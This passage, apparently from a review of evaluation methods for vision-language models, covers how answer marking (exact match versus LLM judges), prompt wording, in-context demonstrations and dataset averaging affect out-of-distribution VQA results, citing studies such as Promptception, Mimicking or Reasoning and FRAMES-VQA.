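| DocVQA (documents) | 18.9–46.1 | 2.4 | 77.8 |
| InfographicVQA | 7.2–9.2 | 2.5 | 50.0 |
| ChartQA, questions by people | 6.6–14.1 | 2.8 | 30.8 |
| ChartQA, questions by machine | 0.0–4.1 | 0.2 | 28.6 |

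GPT-5.4 answered only a sample of each benchmark, so some of its percentages rest on very few errors. On DocVQA, nine of its 200 answers were marked wrong, and the judge accepted seven of those. Even so, the result suggests that when a strong model makes few real mistakes, most of the answers marked wrong can be correct ones in an unexpected form.

Marking by meaning barely changed the ranking of the four open models, swapping one neighbouring pair on TextVQA and one on DocVQA. But on ST-VQA, the average correction was 9.2 points, while the smallest gap between neighbouring models was only 1.4, so small differences in official scores are hard to interpret.

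The share of errors that the judge accepted also varied with the type of answer. It was 39.2% on questions that call for a list or several pieces of text, 36.4% where the model had to read out words or names, and about 21% both for codes and for numbers, dates and yes/no answers. There are more ways to write a list than a number. However, the benchmark an error came from was a better predictor of acceptance than the type of answer, probably because benchmarks also differ in their marking rules and in how many reference answers they provide.

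Simple rules can recover some of the lost credit without running the models again. Ye and colleagues tried rules that trim the model's answer, for example from "Wednesday, May 3, 2006 at 9:00 a.m." to "May 3, 2006", and rules that add equivalent forms of the reference answer. Accuracy rose by 0.26 points with trimming, 1.06 with expanded references, and 1.34 with both. Most of the recoverable credit was therefore lost because the list of accepted answers was too narrow.

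The combined rules recovered only 17% of the answers that the judge had accepted. They turned just four correct answers into errors, but that count doesn't include wrong answers that now pass. The published rates imply that the judge had rejected roughly a tenth of the newly accepted answers.

An older study, *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023), helps explain why rules recover so little. It examined 400 answers that people had accepted but exact match had mostly or entirely rejected. In 34% of cases the question had several good answers, such as "balance" and "pushing" for the purpose of ski poles. In 28% the answer was more or less detailed than the reference, and in 21% it was a synonym. Differences like plurals and spacing accounted for only 6%.

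### How far can we trust the judge?

People checked the judge's verdicts on 570 of the official errors in Ye and colleagues' study. They agreed with 97.6% of its acceptances (precision), and it accepted 95.5% of the answers they considered acceptable (recall). Of every 1,000 official errors, the judge accepted about 315. If these rates hold for all the official errors, about 307 of those 315 were acceptable and the true number of acceptable answers was about 322 (307 / 0.955), so the judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancel out in the total.

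A second judge, from the company Moonshot, accepted 33.7% of the errors, and the two judges' rates for the six benchmarks were almost perfectly correlated. But they disagreed on 10.5% of the individual answers. According to the human check, DeepSeek was wrong on only about 2%, so most of the disagreements were presumably Moonshot's mistakes. So a judge can be good enough for calculating an average but unreliable for identifying which answers a model got wrong.

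The judge in this study is also not given the image, so it can't recognise a correct answer that differs in meaning from every reference. And it reviews only answers that the official rule rejected, so its corrections can raise a score but never lower it. This second problem is probably small. When Mañas and colleagues had people mark about 22,000 answers, 16.3% were acceptable but scored below one half under exact match, while only 1.7% were unacceptable but scored above one half.

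Semantic judges tend to err in the other direction. In the same 2023 study, GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as an answer to "What is this kind of sink called?" Current judges should be better than that, but any leniency matters for OOD tests because it inflates low scores more than high ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show why. Let θ be the true accuracy, q₁ the share of right answers that the judge accepts and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Then, on average,

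judged score = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives the correction

θ = (judged score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7, and a model's true accuracy is 80% on familiar questions and 50% on shifted ones. Under the judge's marking, those scores become 78% and 60%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18, so the model looks more robust than it is.

The correction requires people to mark a sample of answers, which adds uncertainty. With these error rates and a judged score of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten points needs about 200 human-marked answers, even if the test is unlimited in size. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that researchers shouldn't assume a judge has the same error rates for every model. The same caution seems right for datasets, so a comparison of familiar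 and shifted questions needs a human-marked sample from each.

### How much does the prompt change the answers?

*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested 61 kinds of prompt on ten models from 2024, using three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMStar, the university-level MMMU-Pro and the video benchmark MVBench. The prompts varied in instructions and layout, but the content of the images, questions and options stayed the same. Some prompts contained bad grammar, asked for step-by-step reasoning, assigned the model a persona, threatened a penalty or offered a $100 tip.

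Accuracy changed by up to 15% for some models and prompts. Repeated runs of the same prompt on MMStar had a standard deviation below 0.3 points, so chance variation can't explain changes of that size.

The baseline was the simplest prompt, which told the model to answer directly with the option letter. The table compares MMMU-Pro scores under this prompt with the trimmed mean, the average over all prompts after dropping the best and worst 10%.

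| Model | Baseline prompt | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-38B | 59.3 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.5 | 57.8 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 36.6 | 33.1 |

With the baseline prompt, GPT-4o is almost five points behind Gemini and 5.8 points behind InternVL2.5-38B. On the trimmed mean, GPT-4o is slightly ahead of Gemini and 0.1 points behind InternVL2.5-38B. A comparison that uses a single prompt therefore partly measures how well that prompt suits each model.

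The eight open models generally did best with short, plain instructions. Long prompts and formats like JSON lowered their accuracy, and asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help. The two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Gemini, handled complicated formats and bad grammar well. They did better when allowed to reason and worse when they could reply only with a letter.

Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are more sensitive to prompts because they follow instructions more closely. Some of this sensitivity is simply the result of following the prompt. When one prompt instructed the model to act as a careless student who makes frequent mistakes, the proprietary models' accuracy fell by about half, which is little evidence of how well they interpret images. The comparison is also weak evidence about proprietary models in general, because it includes only two of them and,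 in some prompts, the instructions for giving the answer letter differed between proprietary and other models.

Marking explains little of the variation, at least for the two models checked. The program that extracted the chosen letter agreed with a human reading in 99.7% of cases for InternVL2.5-38B and 99.3% for GPT-4o, so the prompts must have changed which options these models chose.

When models write their own answers, the effect of prompt wording depends on how the answers are marked. Ye and colleagues tried seven rewordings of their short-answer prompt. On TextVQA, Qwen2.5-VL scored 86.8% with a prompt that ended "Reply with only the short exact answer" and 25.8% with one that ended "Provide a brief, exact answer". They attribute the drop to longer answers, which fail the official marking rule. Qwen was an outlier. On the same benchmark, an average rewording changed whether the answer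 counted as correct on 6.7% of questions for Gemma3 and 3.7% for InternVL3.

The rates on InfographicVQA were much higher, 29.4% and 15.7%, but they are harder to trust. One of the rewordings asked for "one word or number", which rules out some correct answers. Qwen's best score with any rewording was also 65.1%, compared with 80.1% in the main results, so something besides the wording may have changed between the runs.

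Rewording questions can also change many answers without changing average accuracy. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four vision-language systems on microscope slides of tissue. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8–23% of the answers. *PSF-Med* (2026) compared how often rewording changed the answers of medical models. The rate varied elevenfold across models, and for most of them it was higher on shifted data. Accuracy alone doesn't measure these changes, which matter if the answer is a diagnosis.

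### Can the question itself suggest the answer?

Some of the *Promptception* prompts hint at an option. One says there is a 25% chance that the answer is A, which adds no information when there are four options. Such hints lowered the open models' accuracy.

Singla and colleagues looked for suggestive wording in the questions themselves. Their 540 images come from 21 benchmarks, and each image keeps its original question. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four new questions per image, each from different material:

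- **Question-Guided:** the image and the original question, to be made harder.
- **Subquestion-Guided:** the image and a set of smaller questions about what it shows.
- **Multi-Signal:** the image, the original question, and smaller questions from a chat about the image.
- **Vision-Grounded:** the image alone.

A model that relies on familiar wording should do worst on the Vision-Grounded questions, which are not based on the original text. All eleven models did score lowest on them, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the stronger models' reported totals don't match the paper's results by question category. The last column below gives the average of those category results, weighted by the number of questions in each.

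| Model | Original questions | Vision-Grounded, reported total | Vision-Grounded, from category results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3 | 35.9 | 51.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6 | 31.6 | 47.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1 | 33.3 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 42.0 | 48.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Accuracy on the Vision-Grounded questions is well below accuracy on the originals, whether it is taken from the reported totals or calculated from the category results. For the other new questions, it is unclear whether accuracy is higher or lower than on the originals. GPT-5 mini's reported total on Multi-Signal is 49.4%, but its category results give 61.1%, the same as on the original questions.

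The drop also doesn't show that wording lowered the scores, because the new questions may be harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the Vision-Grounded questions 4.07 out of 5 for difficulty, compared with about 2.5 for the originals, and 1.31 out of 5 for similarity to the originals. Without the image, the smaller open models scored below 10% on both the original questions and every new version, so the new wordings didn't give away many answers. A better test of wording would reword each question but keep its answer the same, as VQA-Rephrasings does.

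Singla and colleagues also tried to train models to rely less on text, using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several answers to each question and makes the model more likely to give those that score above the group's average. A correct answer earned 0.7 points, and presenting the answer properly after the reasoning earned another 0.3. They trained four versions of the small model Qwen3.5-4B, one for each kind of new question, on 440 of the images. On the other 100 images, accuracy rose by 17 to 27 percentage points.

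To test whether the gains carry over, they built an OOD set of 200 questions. They took 160 from six benchmarks that had not contributed to the 540 images, and 40 from ViLP, which targets priors directly. The untrained model scored 40.9%. The version trained on Question-Guided items scored 58.4%, and the other three trained versions scored between 48.6% and 52.6%.

Singla and colleagues acknowledge that better formatting may explain part of the gain on their own images. They regard the OOD result as free of this problem, but it may not be, because a model that has learned to finish its reasoning and state a clear answer will do so on any dataset, and that alone can raise its score. The training clearly helped, but comparing scores with and without the images, before and after training, would better show whether it reduced reliance on text.

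### Wrong answer or unexpected form?

The expected form of the answer often differs between datasets. In the data that Agrawal and colleagues used in 2022, 89% of VQA v2 answers were a single word, compared with 57% in Visual Genome. For example, a model trained on Visual Genome lost marks for answering "snowboarder" when the reference answer in GQA was "man".

Other failures in the same study have nothing to do with style. Asked whether a person cutting carrots was right-handed or left-handed, a model trained on Visual Genome answered "woman". Another model, trained on VQA v2, had mostly learned about chairs from questions like "What is … sitting on?" GQA used the wording "What kind of furniture is …?", and the model's accuracy on questions with the answer "chair" fell from 48% to 38%. Exact match does not distinguish between any of these failures.

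The control that tells them apart is to mark the same outputs again by meaning, then repeat the test under several prompts:

1. Save the model's full answers to both the familiar and the shifted questions.
2. Mark them with the official rule and again with a semantic judge, and have people check a sample from each dataset.
3. Run the model again with several prompts that ask for the same thing, including one that states the expected form.
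4. Compare the gap between familiar and shifted questions under each combination.

Suppose a model scores 75% on familiar questions and 55% on shifted ones when answers are marked by exact match, but 80% and 74% when they are marked by meaning. Then 14 points of the 20-point gap came from the form of the answers. If the remaining six-point gap is similar under every prompt, the shifted questions are probably harder for the model. If it appears with only one prompt, that prompt is the more likely cause.

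Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, made a similar comparison using 12 prompts and six text-only benchmarks. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, the average correlation between the models' rankings under different prompts rose from 0.59 to 0.87 when a semantic judge replaced a count of shared words. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the correlation was 0.96 with either the judge or the rule-based marker, because the rules already allowed for equivalent expressions. A good set of rules can therefore work as well as a judge when answers have a strict form.

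Their most striking result was on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, where the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across prompts fell from 28 points to 0.5. But the marking was not the only change, because the older method on this test took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability and didn't use a written answer.

People also marked a sample of answers from all six benchmarks, and on 27% of the sampled questions the verdict still depended on the prompt. Semantic marking therefore removes the variation caused by strict marking, but not the variation that occurs when a model's answer changes between right and wrong with the prompt. The judge's verdicts may also change with the wording of its own prompt, according to *JudgeSense* (2026). The judge's prompt should therefore stay fixed throughout a comparison, and marking a sample of answers again with a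 second wording would show how much the verdicts depend on it.

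## Do models learn the task from examples, or only the form of the answer?

A prompt can contain demonstrations, which are solved examples before the question. In VQA, each one consists of an image, a question and the correct answer. Demonstrations don't change the model's weights, so anything the model learns from them lasts only for that prompt.

A model may score higher with eight demonstrations than with none because it has learned something about the task, such as the need to read text in the picture. It may instead have learned only that answers should be one or two words long, or it may have copied an answer from a demonstration.

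*Mimicking or Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models learn the task from demonstrations or only the form of the answer. Most OOD tests change the questions and keep the reference data fixed. This one keeps the questions fixed and takes the demonstrations either from the training part of the same VQA dataset (ID) or from a different one (OOD). Both kinds of demonstration show how to answer a question about an image, so a model that learns the task from them should benefit from both. A model that picks up only the typical answers and their format should benefit mainly from the ID demonstrations.

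The test has two weaknesses. TextVQA and OK-VQA share a task only in a broad sense, because the first calls for reading and the second for outside knowledge. VQA questions such as "What colour is the bus?" also make sense without demonstrations, so a strong model may have little left to learn from them. By contrast, if a puzzle uses an invented symbol for an arithmetic operation, a model needs solved examples to work out what the symbol means.

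### Swapping demonstrations between TextVQA and OK-VQA

Huang and colleagues first tested two older models, OpenFlamingo from 2023 and IDEFICS2 from 2024. They asked each model for a single word or phrase and scored the answers by exact match. OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose steadily as they added in-distribution demonstrations, but rose little or not at all with out-of-distribution ones.

They also compared random demonstrations with retrieved ones, which a program selects for their similarity to the new question in both image and text. On OK-VQA, retrieved demonstrations helped OpenFlamingo more than random ones when they were in-distribution, but less when they were out-of-distribution.

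Huang and colleagues suspect that answer format explains much of this. ID demonstrations show the model what form the answers take, while OOD demonstrations with answers in another form may lead it to overlook the instructions. In one case, OpenFlamingo's correct two-word answer failed exact match because the reference answer was one word.

The results for IDEFICS2 only partly fit this account. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of IDEFICS2 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model from 2025.

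| Model | Questions | Demonstrations | None | 16 random | 16 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS2-8B | TextVQA | TextVQA (ID) | 64.62 | 67.54 | 65.94 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | TextVQA | OK-VQA (OOD) | 64.62 | 68.61 | 69.02 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | OK-VQA | OK-VQA (ID) | 56.48 | 57.99 | 59.52 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | OK-VQA | TextVQA (OOD) | 56.48 | 56.51 | 56.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | TextVQA | TextVQA (ID) | 79.13 | 78.06 | 76.23 |
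| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | TextVQA | OK-VQA (OOD) | 79.13 | 77.38 | 75.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | OK-VQA | OK-VQA (ID) | 54.09 | 54.91 | 58.78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | OK-VQA | TextVQA (OOD) | 54.09 | 53.33 | 48.51 |

On OK-VQA, IDEFICS2 behaves much like OpenFlamingo, although retrieving in-distribution demonstrations beats choosing them at random only with 16 demonstrations, not with eight or fewer. On TextVQA, by contrast, demonstrations from OK-VQA help slightly more than TextVQA's own, and retrieval lowers accuracy when the demonstrations come from TextVQA. Perhaps demonstrations from either dataset are enough to show the model that answers should be short.

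Random demonstrations make little difference to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whichever dataset they come from. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to follow the format instruction without demonstrations. But retrieved demonstrations raise its OK-VQA score by 4.7 points when they come from OK-VQA (ID) and lower it by 5.6 points when they come from TextVQA (OOD). The model could be copying answers from the demonstrations, which would explain this gap. A similar OK-VQA question may well have the same answer, whereas the answer to a similar TextVQA question is often text that appears only in that question's image.

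### Copying and majority voting

Earlier work had found signs of copying. In *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024) gave the 9-billion-parameter version of IDEFICS, a 2023 model, 16 random demonstrations on VQA datasets. Removing the demonstration images or replacing them with random ones lowered scores by only 1.2 to 1.5 points. Removing the questions lowered scores by 3.5 points on average, and replacing them with random ones lowered scores by 9.5.

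Retrieval raised its scores by 2–5% on most VQA datasets. To find out why, Baldassini and colleagues compared the model with a simple vote among the retrieved demonstrations. For classification tasks, where each answer is a label, the vote gives each label R the score

score(R) = sum of e^(Sᵢ) over the demonstrations with label R

where Sᵢ is the similarity between demonstration i and the new input. Suppose one retrieved picture of a wolf has a similarity of 0.9 and two pictures of huskies have 0.7 each. "Wolf" scores 2.46 and "husky" scores 4.03, so the vote chooses "husky". This procedure learns nothing about what distinguishes the animals.

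Baldassini and colleagues conclude that the model does no better with retrieved demonstrations than a majority vote would. They also find that it tends to copy the last demonstration's answer. Their retrieval method puts the most similar demonstration last, so the copied answer will often be correct.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?*, found that blanking the demonstration images hardly affected the results, while removing the test question's own image cut VQA performance by up to half. Replacing the demonstration answers with random English words reduced scores to nearly zero, but wrong answers of the right kind, such as "5" instead of "3" for "How many books are there?", did little harm. The demonstrations apparently helped by showing what kind of answer to give, and their correctness mattered much less.

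The design of these older models may partly explain why the demonstration images mattered so little. In Flamingo-type models, each word can draw directly on only the most recent image before it, so information from a demonstration image can reach the new question only through the demonstration's text. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Chen and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Qwen-VL, which has a different design.

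### Newer models and demonstrations with reasoning

A bare answer gives a model little to learn from, so Huang and colleagues added step-by-step reasoning to the demonstrations in their main experiments. They tested models from 2024 and 2025: Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, together with versions of the open models trained to reason before answering.

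A reasoning model should write out its reasoning before answering, so demonstrations with only an answer don't match the output it should produce. Huang and colleagues had each reasoning model solve the demonstration questions, then put the model's reasoning and answers in the prompt. For LLaVA-CoT, the reasoning version of Llama 3.2, this raised accuracy on the science questions of ScienceQA from 84.78% to 90.48% with eight demonstrations. On M³CoT, a dataset of multi-step problems, accuracy rose from 42.28% to 50.99%.

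These gains look less impressive beside the model's scores without demonstrations, which were 94.55% on ScienceQA and 56.26% on M³CoT. On ScienceQA, the answer-only demonstrations had lowered the model's score by 9.8 points, and matching the format recovered 5.7 of those points.

Other models also gained little. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, between giving a model no demonstrations and its best result with one, two, four or eight demonstrations. Answers were scored with answer-matching rules on TextVQA and OK-VQA, and by GPT-4o mini, which judged their meaning, on the other three datasets.

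| Model | TextVQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA | ScienceQA | M³CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | +20.8 | +24.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.6 | +3.9 | +0.1 | −1.3 | −2.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | −0.3 | +2.4 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −2.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO, reasoning | +0.3 | +4.5 | −1.2 | −0.3 | −4.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct answer | +1.4 | +10.0 | +0.5 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning | −1.2 | +2.5 | −0.6 | +1.0 | +3.3 |

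No model in the study gained more than 3.3 points from demonstrations on a judge-marked dataset, even though choosing the best of four results favours the demonstrations. Llama gained over 20 points on both datasets with strict marking and almost nothing on the others. We would expect this if the demonstrations mainly corrected the form of its answers. But the two groups of datasets also differ in content, so the comparison doesn't prove that they did.

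The quality of the reasoning in the demonstrations usually made little difference. Huang and colleagues removed demonstrations that the model had solved wrongly, or gave the model a correct explanation to rewrite in its own format. Most scores changed by a point or two in either direction. For InternVL2.5-4B-MPO, however, removing the wrong solutions raised the M³CoT score with two demonstrations from 55.65% to 62.90%, which was still below its 64.50% with no demonstrations.

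The OOD comparison also gave mixed results for these newer models. On A-OKVQA, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-3B consistently did better with OOD demonstrations than with ID ones. The disadvantage of OOD demonstrations largely disappeared once the formats matched and a judge marked the answers. But most scores were lower than without demonstrations, so this doesn't show that the models learned a task that carries over.

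Some of the models had little room to learn from the demonstrations because they had already trained on the same datasets. InternVL2.5's training data included four of the five, and the 8B version scored 98.07% on ScienceQA without demonstrations. The training data did not include the fifth, M³CoT, yet the same model's score there fell from 62.42% to 57.42% with eight demonstrations, so prior training can't explain all the failures.

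### Separating format from meaning

Marking the same answers by exact match and by meaning shows how much of a gain comes from format. Take an invented example in which eight demonstrations change a model's scores as follows:

| | No demonstrations | Eight demonstrations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 40 | 54 | 14 |
| Semantic judge | 55 | 56 | 1 |
| Right in meaning, rejected for form | 15 | 2 | −13 |

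If exact match accepts only answers that the judge also accepts, then

exact-match gain = judged gain + fall in answers rejected for their form

or 14 = 1 + 13. So 13 of the 14 points, or 93%, come from format. The remaining point may reflect learning, but it could also be chance.

The calculation assumes that the judge is equally reliable in both conditions. A gain in judged accuracy also doesn't prove learning, because a copied answer can be correct in meaning. Huang and colleagues infer the role of format from rejected answers and comparisons between datasets, and don't report both scores for the same OpenFlamingo outputs.

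### Evidence that models use meaning

Two 2024 studies concluded that models use the meaning of demonstrations, but neither provides strong evidence. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What Factors Affect Multi-Modal In-Context Learning?*, measured how much the wording of the demonstration answers overlapped. They reasoned that if Gemini-Pro learned word patterns, more overlap should improve its performance. More overlap helped only with image captions. On VQA and two other kinds of task, performance declined once the overlap score passed 30%.

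But low overlap doesn't rule out format learning. "Tennis", "blue" and "two" share no words, but together they show that a one-word answer is expected. Qin and colleagues' scoring was also sensitive to form. With retrieved demonstrations, Gemini-Pro's VQA score rose from 26.93 to 45.47 on a measure that counts shared words, but only from 85.78 to 89.61 on one that compares meaning. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but shorter answers would score higher on the first.

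Qin and colleagues also found that performance fell by nearly 4% when they included demonstrations from other domains. The source of the demonstrations therefore matters, but either their content or their format could explain the drop.

The other study, *Multimodal Contrastive In-Context Learning* (Miyanishi and Nguyen, 2024), gave models a demonstration in a format they had not trained on. The models had little or no training on prompts with several images, so even a single demonstration was unfamiliar. Performance fell on most datasets, but one model improved in some cases where its initial score was very low. Miyanishi and Nguyen suggest that meaning matters more on hard tasks and format matters more on easy ones.

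They also divided GQA questions by the number of reasoning steps. For a small InternVL model, a demonstration lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 52.5% on questions with one to five steps and raised it from 83.5% to 84.6% on questions with six to nine. The second group has only 65 questions, so the gain is less than one question. The model was also more accurate on this group without the demonstration, although questions with more steps are supposed to be harder. Miyanishi and Nguyen's idea is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it.

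*From Introspection to Best Practices* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found larger effects on unusual tasks. Eight random demonstrations raised the 80-billion-parameter IDEFICS model's accuracy on unanswerable questions from 2.0% to 59.6%, and GPT-4o's accuracy at counting letters in a pictured word from 77.4% to 91.4%.

In a third test, Xu and colleagues swapped "yes" and "no" in the demonstrations. When they chose demonstrations with similar text, the smaller models followed the swapped answers, and their accuracy, scored against the original answers, dropped well below 50%.

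Simple strategies could produce some of these results. The unanswerable test contained no answerable questions, so a model could improve just by saying "I don't know" more often. The yes/no result could come from copying the answers to similar questions. Letter counting is harder to explain this way, although a model might learn from the demonstrations which counts are common.

### Using demonstrations to overcome a prior

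*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study with much better controls. It tests whether demonstrations can make a model rely on the picture when the picture contradicts what the model has learned. Vo and colleagues' test with three-legged birds left open whether such errors come from poor counting or from what the model has learned about birds. If demonstrations of leg counting correct the errors, the model could probably already count the legs.

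The study has five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and describing where one object is relative to another. The usual answer is correct in 650 "real" images and wrong in 510 counterfactual ones. Wang and colleagues put both kinds through the same image generator, so that traces of editing would not distinguish them. Two people then labelled each image without knowing the intended answer. They accepted only 54.5% of the counterfactual candidates.

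Wang and colleagues balanced the demonstrations across the possible answers and, where they could, between real and counterfactual images. They drew ten sets of demonstrations for each combination of task and number of shots, and never included the test image. Questions about the real and counterfactual images have the same wording and answer format, so demonstrations that taught only the format should help equally with both.

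The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, from no demonstrations to 16.

| Model | Counterfactual images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | +15.1 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | +27.2 | +2.9 |

Without demonstrations, the 32B model was wrong on about 13% of real images and 39% of counterfactual ones. Demonstrations reduced its errors on the counterfactual images by 39% but increased those on the real images by 12%, so the difference isn't explained by the real images having less room for improvement.

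The results for individual tasks are less clear. The paper reports the 32B model's gain on counterfactual colours as both 15.3 and 26.7 points, though either figure is far better than its 3.8-point loss on real colours. In the direction task, all the counterfactual objects face up or down and none of the real ones do, so the gain there may reflect improvement on rare directions in general rather than counterfactual ones specifically.

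Models from four other families also improved, by 11.5 to 30.3 points on real and counterfactual images combined. Qwen3.5 27B gained the most, but demonstrations also raised its accuracy at naming directions on plain drawings with no misleading prior, from 15.0% to 99.9%. Without them, it must have misunderstood the question or the required format, so some of its gain on the main images probably came from correcting the same problem.

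### Did the content of the demonstrations matter?

Wang and colleagues changed the contents of the 16 demonstrations to check that the gains didn't come merely from a longer prompt. The table shows how accurately Qwen3-VL 32B counted animal legs on real and counterfactual images combined.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1 |
| Counting animal legs | 54.4 |
| Counting animal legs, with blank images | 28.4 |
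| Counting plain shapes | 43.5 |
| Naming animal colours | 34.6 |
| Naming traffic-sign shapes | 25.2 |

The most informative control replaces the images in the demonstrations with blank ones but keeps the questions, answers and format. Accuracy falls below the level without demonstrations, so seeing that unusual counts are possible is not enough to improve it. But blank images paired with definite answers might confuse a model, so this control may underestimate what the text alone contributes.

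In another control, Wang and colleagues shuffled the answers in 32 demonstrations about plain shapes. The 235B model's accuracy fell from 81.1% without demonstrations to 57.5% with the shuffled ones, while the 2B model's hardly changed. The large model was evidently using the link between each picture and its answer, but the small one seems to have ignored it, much like the older models that Chen and colleagues studied.

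To find the source of the errors inside the model, they also blocked the parts of its image representation that seemed to encode the animal's identity. Without demonstrations, this raised leg-counting accuracy from 32.1% to 46.3%, whereas blocking the same number of random parts lowered it to 28.2%. The model could therefore count some of the legs, but recognising the animal interfered with its counting.

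Wang and colleagues describe a model's answer as a mixture of strategies:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | strategy) × P(strategy | question, image, demonstrations)

Demonstrations change how likely a model is to use each strategy. Suppose a model can either recall how many legs a species usually has or count the legs in the image. In this invented example, counting is right 80% of the time, while recall is always right on real images and always wrong on counterfactual ones. If demonstrations raise the probability of counting from 30% to 70%, accuracy rises from 24% to 56% on counterfactual images but falls from 94% to 86% on real ones, because imperfect counting replaces perfect recall.

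In the leg-counting task, the 32B model similarly gained 32.6 points on counterfactual images and lost 7.0 on real ones. Demonstrations also didn't make weak counting reliable. When Wang and colleagues tested counting on pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, accuracy rose for some numbers of shapes and fell for others.

### Why the findings differ

The two main studies largely agree that demonstrations help little on ordinary questions. The Qwen3-VL models gained almost nothing on real images, and the same was true of most of the newer models in Huang and colleagues' judge-marked tests. A test in which the usual answer is normally correct can't show whether demonstrations make a model rely more on the picture.

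The demonstrations also differ in relevance. Two random OK-VQA questions may have little in common beyond a short answer, whereas 16 leg-counting demonstrations all require the same skill. The leg-counting questions are also worded identically, so only the pictures explain why their answers differ. This may be why blank images hurt performance so much more here than in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

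The number of demonstrations and the size of the model also matter. Huang and colleagues gave their larger models at most eight demonstrations, while Wang and colleagues' larger models were still improving between 16 and 32. Vo and colleagues, whose animal pictures the counting task adapts, had found little benefit from demonstrations. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to too few demonstrations and too little variety in the demonstrations' answers. But 16 or 32 image demonstrations can take up more than 100,000 tokens, and some smaller models did worse with that many.

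The plain-shape control comes closest to a fair OOD test because it changes the pictures but keeps the skill and the answer format. Demonstrations with plain shapes raised leg-counting accuracy by 11.4 points, about half the 22.3-point gain from demonstrations with animals. The model can therefore transfer more than format from one kind of image to another, at least for a skill it already has.

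## How are results from several datasets combined?

Researchers who test a model on several datasets often report an average alongside the separate scores. An average makes models easy to rank, but the ranking can depend on how much weight each dataset gets. An average over datasets that share questions or images can also include the same evidence more than once. FRAMES-VQA is a good case for studying both problems because Huang and colleagues published every score behind their averages.

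### The FRAMES-VQA scores

Huang and colleagues tuned PaliGemma-3B, a small open model from 2024, on the VQA v2 training set and tested it on six near OOD and three far OOD datasets, mainly to find which tuning method best preserves accuracy on shifted data. Besides ordinary tuning, the table includes two methods designed for this purpose. FTP limits how far each layer can move from its pretrained state and learns the limits during training. SPD pulls a layer back towards its pretrained state only when the layer's latest update conflicts with the direction it has moved so far. "Zero-shot" is the pretrained model without tuning.

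| Dataset | Questions | Zero-shot | Ordinary tuning | FTP | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 validation (ID) | 214,354 | 54.42 | 86.29 | 81.77 | 87.39 |
| IV-VQA | 119,907 | 63.95 | 94.43 | 92.61 | 95.25 |
| CV-VQA | 4,141 | 44.72 | 69.36 | 67.93 | 68.85 |
| VQA-Rephrasings | 162,020 | 50.10 | 78.90 | 76.66 | 79.48 |
| VQA-CP | 219,928 | 54.29 | 86.21 | 81.41 | 87.27 |
| VQA-CE | 63,298 | 30.68 | 71.73 | 64.14 | 73.52 |
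| AdVQA | 10,000 | 30.46 | 49.82 | 50.99 | 50.90 |
| **Near OOD average** | | 45.70 | 75.08 | 72.29 | 75.88 |
| TextVQA | 5,000 | 14.86 | 42.08 | 49.12 | 43.56 |
| VizWiz | 3,173 | 16.84 | 22.92 | 25.67 | 23.05 |
| OK-VQA | 5,046 | 28.60 | 48.30 | 51.07 | 50.11 |
| **Far OOD average** | | 20.10 | 37.77 | 41.95 | 38.91 |
| **Overall OOD average** | | 37.17 | 62.64 | 62.18 | 63.55 |

Tuning on VQA v2 raised the score on all nine OOD datasets. Huang and colleagues contrast this with image classification, where tuning often makes a model worse on shifted data. Some of the gain probably comes from answer format, since they used VQA v2's exact-match rule throughout. In a smaller experiment with another model, LLaVA-7B, tuning raised the VQA v2 score from 3.27% to 72.49%. The untuned model very likely understood more than 3.27% of the pictures.

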